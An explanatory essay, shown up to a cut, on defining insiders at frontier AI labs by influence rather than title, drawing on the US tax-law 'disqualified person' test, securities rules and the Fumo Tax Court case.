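# Defining insiders by influence instead of job title: the "disqualified person" test applied to frontier AI labs

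## Who counts as an insider, and which conflicts bear on safety decisions

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. People at these companies decide whether to train, release or halt systems that could do serious harm, and many of them stand to gain or lose money from those decisions. Charities, banks and listed companies face the same kind of problem and handle it with conflict-of-interest rules, which begin with a list of the people they cover. If a lab had to list everyone whose private interests could influence a decision to release or halt a model, the list would plainly include the chief executive and the directors. But an engineer who runs the safety tests may affect the outcome more than a director does, and so may a company that rents computers to the lab, or a founder's spouse.

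An insider is anyone with enough influence over an organisation to significantly affect its decisions, whatever their title. Traders and security staff use the word more narrowly, for people with confidential information about a company and people with access to its systems, respectively. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, uses it for people with access, meaning employees and contractors who could misuse a model, including the chief executive. Access and influence only partly overlap, so a director may be an insider by influence without having access to the systems, and a systems administrator may have access but no influence over decisions.

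### Who owns and governs the labs

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must pursue its stated purpose, but it can own a business. OpenAI started as a nonprofit. After a restructuring in October 2025, that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the company that makes the models. The stake was then worth about $130 billion and came with the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Not For Private Gain, whose advocates had opposed the original plan, describes these terms in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

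The company below the Foundation and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, says its directors must weigh the stockholders' money, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a page for general readers, presents the same balancing as something the law permits. Both descriptions are fair, because Delaware law sets no weights. A PBC director may therefore count lost revenue among the reasons to release a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware narrowed that freedom at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain reports that the PBC's directors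 may consider only the mission on safety and security questions. On those questions, lost revenue can be a proper consideration for Anthropic's directors but an improper one for OpenAI's.

Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to its structure. The trustees, who are intended to have no financial stake, elect a majority of the board.

Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company. People at Alphabet have the final say, and they answer to shareholders for advertising and cloud computing as well as for models. Sometimes a subsidiary's board has an unexpected role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and Europe, says that the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee risk for the purposes of EU law.

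### The decisions at stake

A safety decision is a decision to train, test, release, delay, restrict or stop an AI model, or to set the staff and scope of that work, when serious harm is at stake. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers harms such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

The earliest of these decisions comes before the model exists, when research leaders propose a training run and executives grant it computing power. OpenAI now treats that decision as a safety matter. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, required safeguards during development only once a model reached the "Critical" level of capability. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward,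 according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause followed a security incident and early evidence that a coming model might be Critical for cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. A month after the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of this kind continues. Whoever writes that documentation will influence whether training continues.

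A lab's own staff use a new model before customers can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release. Security and monitoring staff have a say in it, and so, presumably, do the research managers who want the model for their own work. In-house evaluators test the model throughout, choosing the tests and writing up the results. Outside assessors now sometimes work beside them, as in the pilot described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Evaluators seldom have a vote on release, but they determine what the people who vote know about the model.

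Release decisions have the most formal procedure. At OpenAI, an internal panel of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and senior management approves or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board oversees the result. At Anthropic, specialists draft periodic Risk Reports and colleagues criticise them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. The board and the trustees ordinarily hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other developers' models already pose. A list of Anthropic's directors and trustees would therefore omit the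 Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who usually make the decision.

After release, a lab may have to restrict a model, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. At OpenAI, response teams investigate and contain incidents, and alerts may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Withdrawing a model altogether would presumably require a decision by senior executives. By then customers have built products on the model, so withdrawing it could hurt them too.

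Decisions about staff and rules are easy to overlook because they aren't framed as decisions about a particular model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, a manager who moves ten evaluators to other work can determine how much testing a model gets, months before anyone proposes to release it. The same is true of whoever drafts the safety rules. At OpenAI, those who may propose changes to the governance framework include the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees.

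### Influence and interest

A conflict of interest is a personal, financial or loyalty interest that could be served by deciding a question other than on its merits. It can do damage only if whoever has that interest also has influence over the decision.

A financial interest in a lab can bear on its safety decisions when the person who holds it, or someone in their household, has influence over those decisions. Suppose a dentist owns $2 million of shares in a lab and would lose a tenth of that if the lab delayed its next model by six months. He knows nobody at the lab and can't hurry the release, so his interest is harmless. The lab's head of testing can delay the model with one memo, but she owns no shares and her salary is the same either way. She may misjudge the danger, but not because of money. If the two marry, a memo that delays the model by six months would cost her household $200,000,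 even though her title, pay and duties haven't changed.

She may still write the cautious memo, because a conflict is only a risk of bad judgement, and many people with conflicts decide well. A lab can deal with a conflict by removing either the interest or the influence. Here, the couple can sell the shares, or she can recuse herself, which means leaving this decision to a colleague because of the conflict. Recusal works only if the lab knows about both her memo and her marriage.

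Anthropic comes close to a working definition of its own in its terms for external reviewers of Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting chain must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company, which means family, a romantic partner or a shared home. Anthropic also should not choose a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. This standard for people who comment on a decision is strict, and a lab could hardly apply it to the staff who make the decision, since labs pay their staff partly in shares.

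Some conflicts of interest involve no private gain. In November 2025, all but one of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the company it controls, and Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious people could keep the two sets of duties separate. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to further shares, which pays out if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The advocates feared that this could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when caution would be better for the public, even though no director would personally receive the money. Other interests favour delay. An adviser with shares in a rival lab gains when a release is late, so a warning from that adviser deserves the same scrutiny as reassurance from a shareholder in the lab itself.

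### Titles and functions

A title-based test identifies insiders by the office they hold, while a functional test identifies them by what they can do or control. Titles have the advantage that anyone can check them, and people know in advance whether the rule applies to them. A functional test requires finding out how an organisation really works, and people can argue about the answer for years.

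US securities law defines executive officers by both job title and influence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to identify these officers, describe their business experience and disclose certain legal proceedings against them. The definition, known as Rule 3b-7, is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.3b–7* (2012). It covers the president, any vice president in charge of a principal unit, division or function (such as sales or finance), any other officer who makes policy, and "any other person who performs similar policy making functions", even if that person holds no office. An executive of a subsidiary can also count as an executive officer of the parent if they make policy for the parent, which would matter for a lab inside a listed group.

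Companies find it easy to apply the listed offices but hard to apply the rest of the definition. The law firm Williams Mullen observed in *Who are your Section 16 officers?* (2013) that the SEC has given little guidance on what making policy means, beyond a note to a related rule that excludes insignificant policy-making. Courts consider a person's duties as well as their title, so a company cannot hide a powerful manager by calling him a consultant, but they have not treated influence alone as enough.

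The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2013) drew that distinction in the case of Gary Prince, director of mergers and acquisitions at Integral Systems. Prince had a fraud conviction, which Integral would have had to disclose if he was an executive officer. He ran the acquisitions programme, was in the small group that advised the chief executive on policy and, as Williams Mullen notes, was among the five best-paid people in the company. The court applied a functional test and accepted that he had substantial influence over acquisitions, but held that he was not an officer because the chief executive made the final decisions. The judge noted that the SEC could have compared Prince to a vice president in charge of a principal function, but nobody had argued this and the court left the question open.

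By the same reasoning, serving on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would not make someone an executive officer, since the group makes recommendations to senior management, which decides. The evaluators whose results the group reads would fit the definition even less. The US tax test for a disqualified person depends on substantial influence itself, which the court found Prince had.

Job titles at the labs are a particularly poor guide to influence. Researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic often share the title "member of technical staff", which covers a wide range of seniority. A former chief technology officer of the software company Workday took it on joining Anthropic, according to 1001rss' *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*, a 2026 repost of a Business Insider story. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, switched to it from chief product officer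 at Anthropic. The company tells applicants that its engineers have as much input into its direction as anyone else. A list of officers would have dropped Krieger when he changed titles, although people rarely lose their influence as soon as they leave a post.

Share ownership also gives many people without senior titles a financial interest in avoiding delays. If a delay takes 5 percent off the company's value, an engineer with $6 million in shares loses $300,000, while an outside director with no shares loses nothing. A rule that covers the director but not the engineer leaves out the person with more financial reason to oppose the delay.

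Investors may have no title at all. Anthropic has created a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, and it states in the filing that the holders are primarily "strategic business partners". A lab can rely on such a partner for computing or customers even if the partner has no vote or board seat. The partner can then press for an early release during a commercial negotiation, and a list of directors and officers would not show its part in the decision.

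## The US tax test for a disqualified person

Charities, too, have powerful outsiders with no title, such as a contractor who runs the fundraising or a donor who pays for much of the work. US tax law deals with them through the category of "disqualified person", which covers anyone who was in a position to exercise substantial influence over the charity in the past five years, plus certain relatives and companies. Despite the name, a disqualified person may still work for the charity, sell to it and sit on its board. The status exposes them to a tax only if the charity gives them more than it gets in return.

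### Why Congress created the tax

A US charity is exempt from income tax on condition that its earnings don't enrich insiders. Until 1996, the only penalty the tax code specifically authorised for a breach was revoking the exemption, according to *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 65* (2024), a handbook from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The IRS seldom used this penalty. Gourevitch (1994), a tax specialist at the research service that advises Congress, explained that revocation often punished the wrong people. One university had given its president a large salary, loans (one interest-free) and an expensive residence with maid service. If the IRS had revoked the university's exemption, the students and staff would have suffered and the president could have kept the money.

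That university's case was one of eight that IRS officials described at congressional hearings in 1993 and 1994. In another, an officer of a charity for the poor and some of the officer's relatives spent the charity's money on vacations and home improvements. In a third, a fundraising company kept as its fee almost everything it collected for several charities. A rule limited to directors and officers would not have covered the relatives or the fundraising company.

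Two health care bills in 1994 would have taxed the insiders themselves. They failed, but in July 1996 Congress passed a similar tax, section 4958 of the tax code, and backdated it to September 1995. The 1994 bills counted people outside management as insiders if they had substantial influence, including physicians who did substantial work for a hospital under contract. According to *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, part of the IRS staff manual, the House committee behind the 1996 law took a narrower view of physicians, counting them only if they were in a position to exercise substantial influence over the hospital. The IRS can still revoke an organisation's tax exemption, but the committee expected it to do so only when the organisation no longer operates as a charity.

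### What an insider has to pay

The tax applies to an excess benefit transaction, a deal in which a charity gives a disqualified person more than it receives in return. Suppose a charity pays one of its directors $900,000 for a building with a market value of $500,000. The director owes 25 percent of the $400,000 excess, or $100,000. She must also correct the deal, chiefly by returning the excess. If she hasn't done so by the time the IRS sends her a formal notice or assesses the tax, she owes a further 200 percent, or $800,000. The IRS can cancel this larger tax if she corrects the deal within a later 90-day period, as the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* explains.

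Managers who knowingly approve such a deal owe a separate tax of 10 percent of the excess. That would be $40,000 here, but the law caps the tax at $20,000 per transaction for all the managers together. Managers who opposed the deal owe nothing, but those who stayed silent when they had a duty to speak may owe the tax. Managers ordinarily don't owe it if they relied on a lawyer's reasoned written opinion or if their board followed a set approval procedure. Because the cap is so low, the tax on the recipient is the main deterrent to large overpayments.

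The tax on managers applies to fewer people than the tax on recipients. According to the IRS manual, someone who can only recommend decisions isn't an officer for this purpose. Someone in the position of Gary Prince, the acquisitions director whose chief executive made the final decisions, might therefore not owe the managers' tax but still be a disqualified person if the charity overpaid him.

Fixed payments under a person's first written contract with the charity are exempt, even when they are too high, if the person was not a disqualified person just before signing. A new chief executive who negotiates an excessive starting salary does not owe the tax on it, presumably because she had no influence over the charity when she negotiated. The exemption ends if the parties extend the contract or change the pay by more than an incidental amount.

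### Past influence, relatives and controlled companies

The Treasury Department defined a disqualified person in detail in Regulation 53.4958-3, which took effect in January 2002. eCFR's *§ 53.4958-3 Definition of disqualified person* reproduces the text with its 13 worked examples. The test covers the five years before a deal. If a hospital's chief executive resigns on 31 March 2027 and sells the hospital some land in January 2032, she is still a disqualified person because she ran the hospital during part of that period. If she waits until May 2032 to sell, she is no longer disqualified, unless she has kept her influence in some other way.

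The lookback period prevents an insider from avoiding the tax by resigning the day before selling the charity an overpriced building. It doesn't cover people who become insiders after a deal. Gourevitch noticed this gap in the 1994 bills, which had the same five-year period. A group of physicians could sell their practice to a hospital at a grossly inflated price and then join its staff, and the tax would probably not apply. He suggested also counting anyone who became an insider in the five years after a deal, but the period in the regulation still ends on the day of the deal.

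A disqualified person's spouse, ancestors, siblings (including half-siblings), children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren also count as disqualified persons, as do the spouses of those siblings and descendants. The IRS doesn't have to show that any of these relatives has influence over the charity. The rule is easy to apply, and it stops an insider from directing an overpayment to a brother instead of taking it himself.

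The list of relatives omits cousins, nieces, close friends and unmarried partners, though a partner who shares an insider's home may benefit from an overpayment as much as a spouse would. Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers do cover romantic partners and shared homes. The status also does not pass from one relative to another. A chief executive's husband is a disqualified person because of her influence, but his brother is not, because the husband counts only as a relative.

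A corporation is also a disqualified person if disqualified persons together own more than 35 percent of its voting power. The same threshold applies to shares of a partnership's profits and to beneficial interests in a trust or estate, meaning rights to benefit from its assets. For example, if a charity's director owns 20 percent of a catering company's voting shares and her sister owns 16 percent, the company is a disqualified person because they own 36 percent together. Indirect holdings count, so the sisters can't avoid the rule by putting their shares in a holding company. Votes that someone casts only as a director or trustee of the company don't count, because they bring no share of its profits.

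### People whose powers are enough

Some people are disqualified persons because of the powers they hold, and the IRS doesn't have to weigh any other facts. The largest group is the voting members of the governing body. For them the test is as formal as any list of job titles, so a director who never speaks at meetings still qualifies. The IRS would have to look at other facts to decide whether an influential observer without a vote does too.

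The rule for chief executives is closer to a functional test. It covers anyone who, "regardless of title", has ultimate responsibility for carrying out the board's decisions or for supervising the organisation's management, administration or operation. Presidents, chief executives and chief operating officers are presumed to have that responsibility unless they show otherwise. If two people share it, the rule covers both. A similar rule covers whoever has ultimate responsibility for the finances, usually the treasurer or chief financial officer. The purpose is presumably to stop a charity from avoiding the rule by giving its real head a modest title, without requiring the IRS to investigate every chief executive.

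In one of the Treasury's examples, a school's headmaster reports to a board of trustees but can hire staff, change the curriculum and discipline students without consulting the board. He is a disqualified person because he has ultimate responsibility for running the school, even though the board could overrule or dismiss him. This test is easier to meet than the one the court applied to executive officers in Prince's case.

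Ultimate responsibility can also belong to a company that the charity didn't hire directly. In another example, a charity that owns one hospital puts it into a joint company with a for-profit hospital chain, and its share of the joint company becomes its only asset. The joint company hires a management firm and gives it broad discretion to run the hospital day to day, under the supervision of the joint company's board. The firm has no contract with the charity and no seat on the charity's board, but it is a disqualified person because it runs the hospital on which the charity's exempt purpose depends. IRS officials said in *Excise Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions* (2002), the explanation that accompanied the final regulation, that they had revised this example to show that ultimate responsibility is enough on its own. They also used the example to answer a commenter who had asked whether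 only individuals could have substantial influence.

A further rule applies only to hospitals. If a hospital takes part in a provider-sponsored organisation (a kind of health plan run by care providers), anyone with a material financial interest in that organisation counts as having substantial influence over the hospital.

### People the regulation excludes

The regulation also excludes other charities from being disqualified persons, presumably because money that one charity overpays to another still serves a charitable purpose. Social welfare organisations, a separate class of tax-exempt body that may do some political campaigning, are excluded only in their dealings with each other. A commenter asked the IRS to exclude them in their dealings with charities too. Officials refused, because charities are barred from campaigning and could get around that ban by overpaying a social welfare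 organisation.

The exclusion that affects the most people is for lower-paid employees. An employee is outside the test for any year in which their pay and other benefits from the charity fall below the tax code's threshold for a highly compensated employee, which was $110,000 for 2009 and is updated periodically. The exclusion doesn't apply to directors, chief executives, disqualified persons' relatives or substantial contributors, who are donors above a threshold in the tax code. Because of it, charities don't have to examine the influence of every receptionist and nurse, but it also excludes a modestly paid assistant whom the chief executive relies on for every decision.

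Two examples about an artist with a part-time job at a museum show how the threshold works. In the first, she earns less than the threshold and has no other connection to the museum, so she isn't a disqualified person. In the second, the museum also buys one of her paintings, and the price takes her total over the threshold. Whether she is a disqualified person then depends on all the facts.

### Managing part of an organisation

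For people whom the regulation does not automatically include or exclude as disqualified persons, the Treasury listed seven facts that tend to show substantial influence and five that tend to show its absence. It set no weights or formula, and other facts can count too.

Two of the seven facts concern managers below the top. The first is authority, alone or with others, over a substantial portion of the organisation's capital spending, operating budget or staff pay. This matters because a person who controls the money can direct it to themselves or to people who will return the favour. The second is managing a distinct part of the organisation that accounts for a substantial portion of its activities, assets, income or expenses. Colleagues may hesitate to refuse someone who runs a part of the organisation they all depend on. A commenter called the second fact redundant, but the IRS replied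 that one person may control a budget while another manages the work.

It counts against a finding of influence if a person takes no part in management decisions that affect the whole organisation or a substantial part of it. The same is true if the person's direct supervisor is not a disqualified person, since someone two levels below the nearest influential manager will rarely have much influence over the whole organisation. Job level is an imperfect guide, though, because a junior specialist may have influence with the chief executive.

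The examples on eCFR include two academics at the same large university. The dean of the law school is a disqualified person, even though she doesn't sit on the university's governing body. She plays a key role in hiring the school's faculty and determines a substantial portion of its budget, and the school brings in a substantial share of the university's income, including gifts from alumni. A department chair also supervises faculty, approves courses and oversees a budget, and like the dean he earns more than the pay threshold, but he is not a disqualified person because his department is too small a part of the university.

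The outcome therefore depends on the size of their units. Size is a reasonable guide to who can extract money from a university, but a poor guide to some other kinds of influence. A university's research ethics office may have three staff and no income, yet be able to stop any experiment on campus. A lawyer could argue that this power is a relevant fact, since the lists are open-ended, but none of the seven listed facts describes a small office with the power to block other people's work.

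Two hospital doctors show the difference between influence and a financial interest. The head of cardiology is a disqualified person because he sets the criteria for the cardiologists' bonuses and allocates the budget of a department that brings in many of the hospital's patients. His own salary and benefits are fixed, so his pay doesn't rise with the department's revenue. The radiologist is not a disqualified person, even though she can earn a bonus based on her department's revenue and so has more reason than he does to want that revenue to grow. Most of her pay is a fixed salary, and she tells staff how to assist with her own work but manages no substantial part of the hospital.

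Neither pair of examples shows how large a "substantial portion" is. The commenter who wanted to drop the fact about managing a distinct part proposed, as an alternative, a 15 percent safe harbour, below which a manager would not count. The IRS declined, saying it would consider size along with everything else. So the head of a department that brings in 12 percent of a hospital's income can't be sure whether he is an insider. With a fixed line, he would know, but hospitals would also have a reason to split a powerful department into two smaller ones.

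### Pay, ownership and outside control

Pay that comes primarily from revenue the person controls also points to influence. Such a person can increase their own pay without asking the board. The Treasury's example is a charity that raises money through bingo. A company promotes and runs the games, supplies the staff and equipment, pays the charity a set percentage of the revenue and keeps the rest. The charity provides only the hall, and the games bring in more than half of its annual revenue. The bingo company is a disqualified person because it controls the revenue its pay comes from and because it manages an activity that produces a substantial portion of the charity's income.

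A commenter objected that pay from revenue a person controls should count only if that revenue is a substantial part of the charity's total. Otherwise, the manager of a small museum café who is paid out of its takings would have one of the seven facts against her. The IRS kept the wording because this is only one fact among many. The manager probably would not be a disqualified person, since she takes no part in larger decisions, but she would need the rest of the analysis to show that.

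The bingo example suggests that the regulation could also cover the fundraising company from the congressional hearings. Gourevitch thought the 1994 bills would not have covered it, because it wasn't an insider. Under the regulation, though, a fundraiser that controls a campaign and is paid from the proceeds looks much like the bingo company. Its first contract might still be exempt if the fee followed a fixed formula, so the tax might apply only after a renewal.

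Two more facts keep insiders from using an organisation to avoid the test. The first is a controlling interest, by votes or by value, in a corporation, partnership or trust that is a disqualified person. In the bingo example, a man who owns most of the company's stock and helps manage it is also a disqualified person, because he can use the company's influence as his own. The second concerns an organisation without shares, such as a nonprofit association, that disqualified persons control directly or indirectly. The 35 percent rule measures votes, profits or beneficial interests, and an association may have none of these. Without this provision, a charity's directors could set up an association and have the charity overpay it.

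### Advisers and members of religious orders

A contractor is less likely to be considered influential if their only relationship with the organisation is giving professional advice, without authority to make decisions, on transactions from which they gain nothing beyond customary fees. An accountant who advises a museum on tax for a fee, and has no other tie to it, is not a disqualified person. Charities can therefore take ordinary legal and financial advice without treating each adviser as an insider.

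At a public hearing, a speaker objected that professional advisers have great influence over charities, even if they choose not to use it. The objection has force because the definition depends on being in a position to exercise influence, whether or not anyone exercises it, and a board that always follows its lawyer's advice has in practice let the lawyer decide. The IRS kept the provision, saying that its conditions gave enough protection and that officials could still find an adviser to be a disqualified person on all the facts. The conditions exclude the most worrying cases from the provision, such as an investment adviser who recommends a fund that pays her a commission. They are a better test of an adviser's financial interest in a deal than of how closely the board follows the advice.

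The Treasury also lists a genuine vow of poverty, taken as an employee or agent of a religious organisation or on its behalf, as evidence that a person lacks influence. But a nun who runs a large department in a Catholic hospital may have as much power there as any other manager. An overpayment is unlikely to enrich her, because she has promised not to keep wealth for herself. The vow is therefore relevant to her motive but hardly to her influence.

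### Founders, donors and members

Having founded the organisation is evidence of influence. A founder may have chosen the first directors and hired the senior staff, and people may still defer to her after she has left every formal post. Founding the organisation counts however long ago it happened, unlike past positions, which are subject to a five-year lookback. But it is only one factor, so a founder who left decades ago and lost touch with everyone could still fall outside the test.

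The last of the seven facts is that the person is a substantial contributor. A charity that depends on a few large gifts may do favours for the people who give them. A substantial contributor has given more than $5,000 in total and more than 2 percent of all the gifts and bequests the organisation received. For section 4958, only gifts from the current tax year and the previous four count.

Suppose a charity received $4 million in gifts from 2022 through 2026, which makes the 2 percent threshold $80,000. A donor who gave $30,000 in each of three of those years has given $90,000, so she is a substantial contributor. Another donor gave $500,000 in 2019 and $10,000 in 2025. He is far below the threshold because the 2019 gift no longer counts, even though the charity may owe its existence to him.

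Treasury Regulations' *§ 1.507-6 Substantial contributor defined* explains the calculation. The charity compares the totals on the last day of its tax year, so a late gift from someone else can change the result. If the river charity receives a $1 million bequest in December 2026, its total rises to $5 million and the threshold rises to $100,000, so the donor of $90,000 is no longer above it. Spouses' gifts count together, so a $15,000 gift from her husband in 2025 would bring the couple's total to $105,000 and put her back above the threshold.

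The $5,000 minimum matters only for organisations that received less than $250,000 in gifts over the period. For large organisations, the percentage can set a very high threshold. If a charity received $1 billion over five years, the threshold is $20 million, and a donor of $15 million would fall below it even if the charity's staff always responded to that donor quickly.

A substantial contributor isn't automatically a disqualified person. If the charity offers the same special treatment to everyone who makes a comparable gift in a broad appeal, that also counts against a finding of influence. In one example, a theatre promises an opening-night party and a special telephone number to anyone who gives a certain sum towards its new building. A regular subscriber who gives that sum becomes a substantial contributor but not a disqualified person, because many other donors can have the same privileges.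 The result might differ if the theatre let her choose next season's plays.

A member of a large charity who can vote on directors and mergers, and who occasionally makes a modest donation, is not a disqualified person if every other member has the same vote.

### The fixed list for private foundations

Congress had tried a more mechanical definition decades earlier. Section 4946 of the tax code identifies the insiders of a private foundation, a charity that depends on a small number of donors, often one family. The IRS's *IRC Section 4946* lists substantial contributors, the foundation's managers, people who own more than 20 percent of a business or other entity that is a substantial contributor, and certain relatives of these people. Corporations, partnerships and trusts also count if these people hold more than 35 percent. For some purposes the list also includes related foundations and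 government officials, including every elected legislator. Section 4958 has no category for legislators, so the IRS must show that a particular politician has influence over a particular charity.

The list gives greater certainty, because a foundation can identify most of its insiders from good records of its donors and their families. In *Graham v. Commissioner* (2002), a man didn't owe the tax on dealings with a foundation because he had given less than 2 percent of its total contributions, so the court didn't have to decide how much the foundation's directors deferred to him.

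But the same certainty can include people with little influence and leave out others who have a great deal. In *Rockefeller v. United States* (1982), the court held that a man was a disqualified person because he descended from a substantial contributor who had died. Donor status also lasts much longer under section 4946. In one Treasury Regulations example, a donor gave $10,000 to a foundation that had received $100,000 in all. Three days into the next tax year, a $1 million bequest reduced his share to less than 1 percent, but he remained a substantial contributor. He could lose that status only if neither he nor his family gave to the foundation or managed it for ten years, and the IRS found his gifts insignificant compared with another donor's.

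Section 4946, like section 4958, defines insiders partly by their authority instead of their title. It counts as an officer anyone who regularly exercises general authority over a foundation's administrative or policy decisions. The IRS has applied this reasoning to bank employees who ran a trust from day to day, even though they answered to the bank's directors. The two sections differ on siblings, whom section 4958 includes automatically and section 4946 leaves out.

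The consequences of being an insider differ more sharply between private foundations and public charities. From 1950, private foundations could deal with their insiders at a fair price. In 1965 the Treasury reported that this rule had worked badly because the IRS had to judge the fairness of each salary, loan and sale. Congress responded in 1969 by banning most deals between a foundation and its insiders, whatever the price, though reasonable pay remained lawful. When the Treasury proposed a tax for public charities in 1994, it did not ask for a similar ban. According to Gourevitch, its reason was that public charities face more public scrutiny. As a practical objection to bans, he also notes that hospitals and universities often use housing loans to recruit staff.

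These differences help explain why an uncertain definition is tolerable in section 4958. A hospital manager who turns out to be a disqualified person owes nothing if the hospital paid him a fair price, so a mistake about his status usually costs him little. At a private foundation, the same mistake can make an otherwise fair sale unlawful, so people there have a greater need to know in advance whether they are insiders.

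### The limits of the test

Section 4958 applies to public charities, social welfare organisations and certain nonprofit health insurers, including any that had that status in the five years before a deal. It doesn't apply to private foundations, most government bodies or foreign charities that get nearly all their support from outside the United States. It also doesn't apply to ordinary companies or public benefit corporations, because they aren't tax-exempt, so it doesn't bind Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, so the test could apply to its own dealings and to any benefits it passes through a company it controls. Lawyers must judge influence separately for each tax-exempt organisation in a group.

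The other limit is that the tax depends on price. Gourevitch described a hospital that rents an empty office building from several of its physicians at the market rate, although it has no use for the space. The physicians may well be insiders, and the hospital has wasted its money, but the tax would probably not apply because the hospital hasn't paid more than the lease is worth.

A decision can also benefit an insider when the charity pays that person nothing. Suppose a hospital director owns 2 percent of a company that makes pacemakers, and she persuades the other directors to delay a warning about a faulty model. She is a disqualified person because she votes on the board. The delay protects the value of her shares and puts patients at risk, but the hospital has given her no economic benefit, so section 4958 imposes no tax.

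## How a court applied the test to a state senator outside the charity's management

Vincent Fumo represented part of Philadelphia in the Pennsylvania State Senate for three decades. He was never an officer, director, trustee or employee of Citizens Alliance for Better Neighborhoods, a charity that cleaned streets, shovelled snow and removed graffiti in his district. The charity bought him tools, paid for a bulldozer on his farm and let him use its cars. When the IRS pursued him for the section 4958 tax, he argued that it couldn't apply to someone with no formal position. In *Vincent J. Fumo v. Commissioner* (2021), Judge Albert Lauber of the U.S. Tax Court rejected that argument and held that Fumo was a disqualified person from 2002 through 2004.

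### Fumo's hold on the charity

In 1991 three members of Fumo's Senate staff set up the organisation on his instructions. One of them, Frank DiCicco, was its president until 1999. Another, Ruth Arnao, was its first secretary and later its executive director, while also working for Fumo.

Fumo raised nearly all the money. He chaired a Senate appropriations committee, and between 1991 and 2004 he used his position to help secure at least $15 million in public grants and a similar amount from private sources. The private money included $17 million from a public utility, which paid after Fumo agreed to drop a lawsuit against it.

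Arnao ran the charity from day to day, but Fumo approved most of its significant projects and directed many of its large purchases, including the building that housed his own district office. At his criminal trial in 2009, he said of his role at the charity, "I don't have a title or a job. Do I have influence? Yes."

### The court's reasoning

The IRS asked the court to decide Fumo's status without a trial, which a court can do only if the important facts are not genuinely disputed. Lauber worked through the Treasury's list of facts that point to influence, starting with whether Fumo had founded the charity. Fumo said he hadn't, because his staff had signed the incorporation papers. He also argued that forming an organisation was different from founding it. Lauber called these arguments "hypertechnical". Fumo had testified that he created the charity and that it wouldn't exist without him.

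It was harder to decide whether Fumo was a substantial contributor, because he doesn't appear to have given the charity any of his own money. The court treated his fundraising as similar to a large donation, though it wasn't on the Treasury's list of factors. A donor who gives 2 percent of a charity's money presumably has influence because the donor could stop giving, and Fumo was responsible for almost all of the charity's funding. By the same reasoning, someone who persuades others to invest in a company could have influence over it without owning any shares.

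Fumo had no formal authority over the charity's budget either. But the officers who did have it were on his Senate staff, so the court found that he controlled a substantial portion of the spending through them.

Lauber thought the clearest sign that Fumo could influence the charity was that he had done so for years. The criminal court had ordered Fumo to repay the charity $1,165,317, and Lauber reasoned that Fumo couldn't have caused a loss of that size without substantial influence. Fumo also conceded that he had a "proven conspiratorial relationship" with Arnao, which Lauber said was enough on its own to establish substantial influence for the years she was executive director.

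Fumo's main argument was that "position" in the phrase "in a position to exercise substantial influence" means a job title. Lauber replied that the word can also mean an advantageous situation, which fits the sentence better. The House committee behind the 1996 law had written that a person could be in such a position "by virtue of being an organization manager or otherwise". The Treasury's examples also include a company that runs a charity's bingo games and that company's main shareholder, neither of which holds an office at the charity. Under Fumo's reading, the section 4958 test would have depended largely on job titles.

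Fumo had also testified that he "did not make all the decisions", but this didn't help him, because under section 4958 a person can share power with others and still have substantial influence. In Gary Prince's securities case, by contrast, the deciding issue was who had the final say.

Two of the charity's board members had testified that, as far as they knew, Fumo did not control it. The court gave this little weight, partly because admitting that they knew of his control could have exposed them to the managers' tax. They may still have been telling the truth, since both had joined the board at Arnao's urging. In that case, a list of insiders written by the board would have left out Fumo, the most powerful person in the organisation.

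Fumo's admissions made this an easy case. At his criminal trial, a prosecutor read him the IRS's definition of a disqualified person, and he agreed that he met it. The ruling is therefore good evidence that a person can be an insider without a title, but it gives little guidance on how much influence is enough when the person denies having any.

### What he received and what he owed

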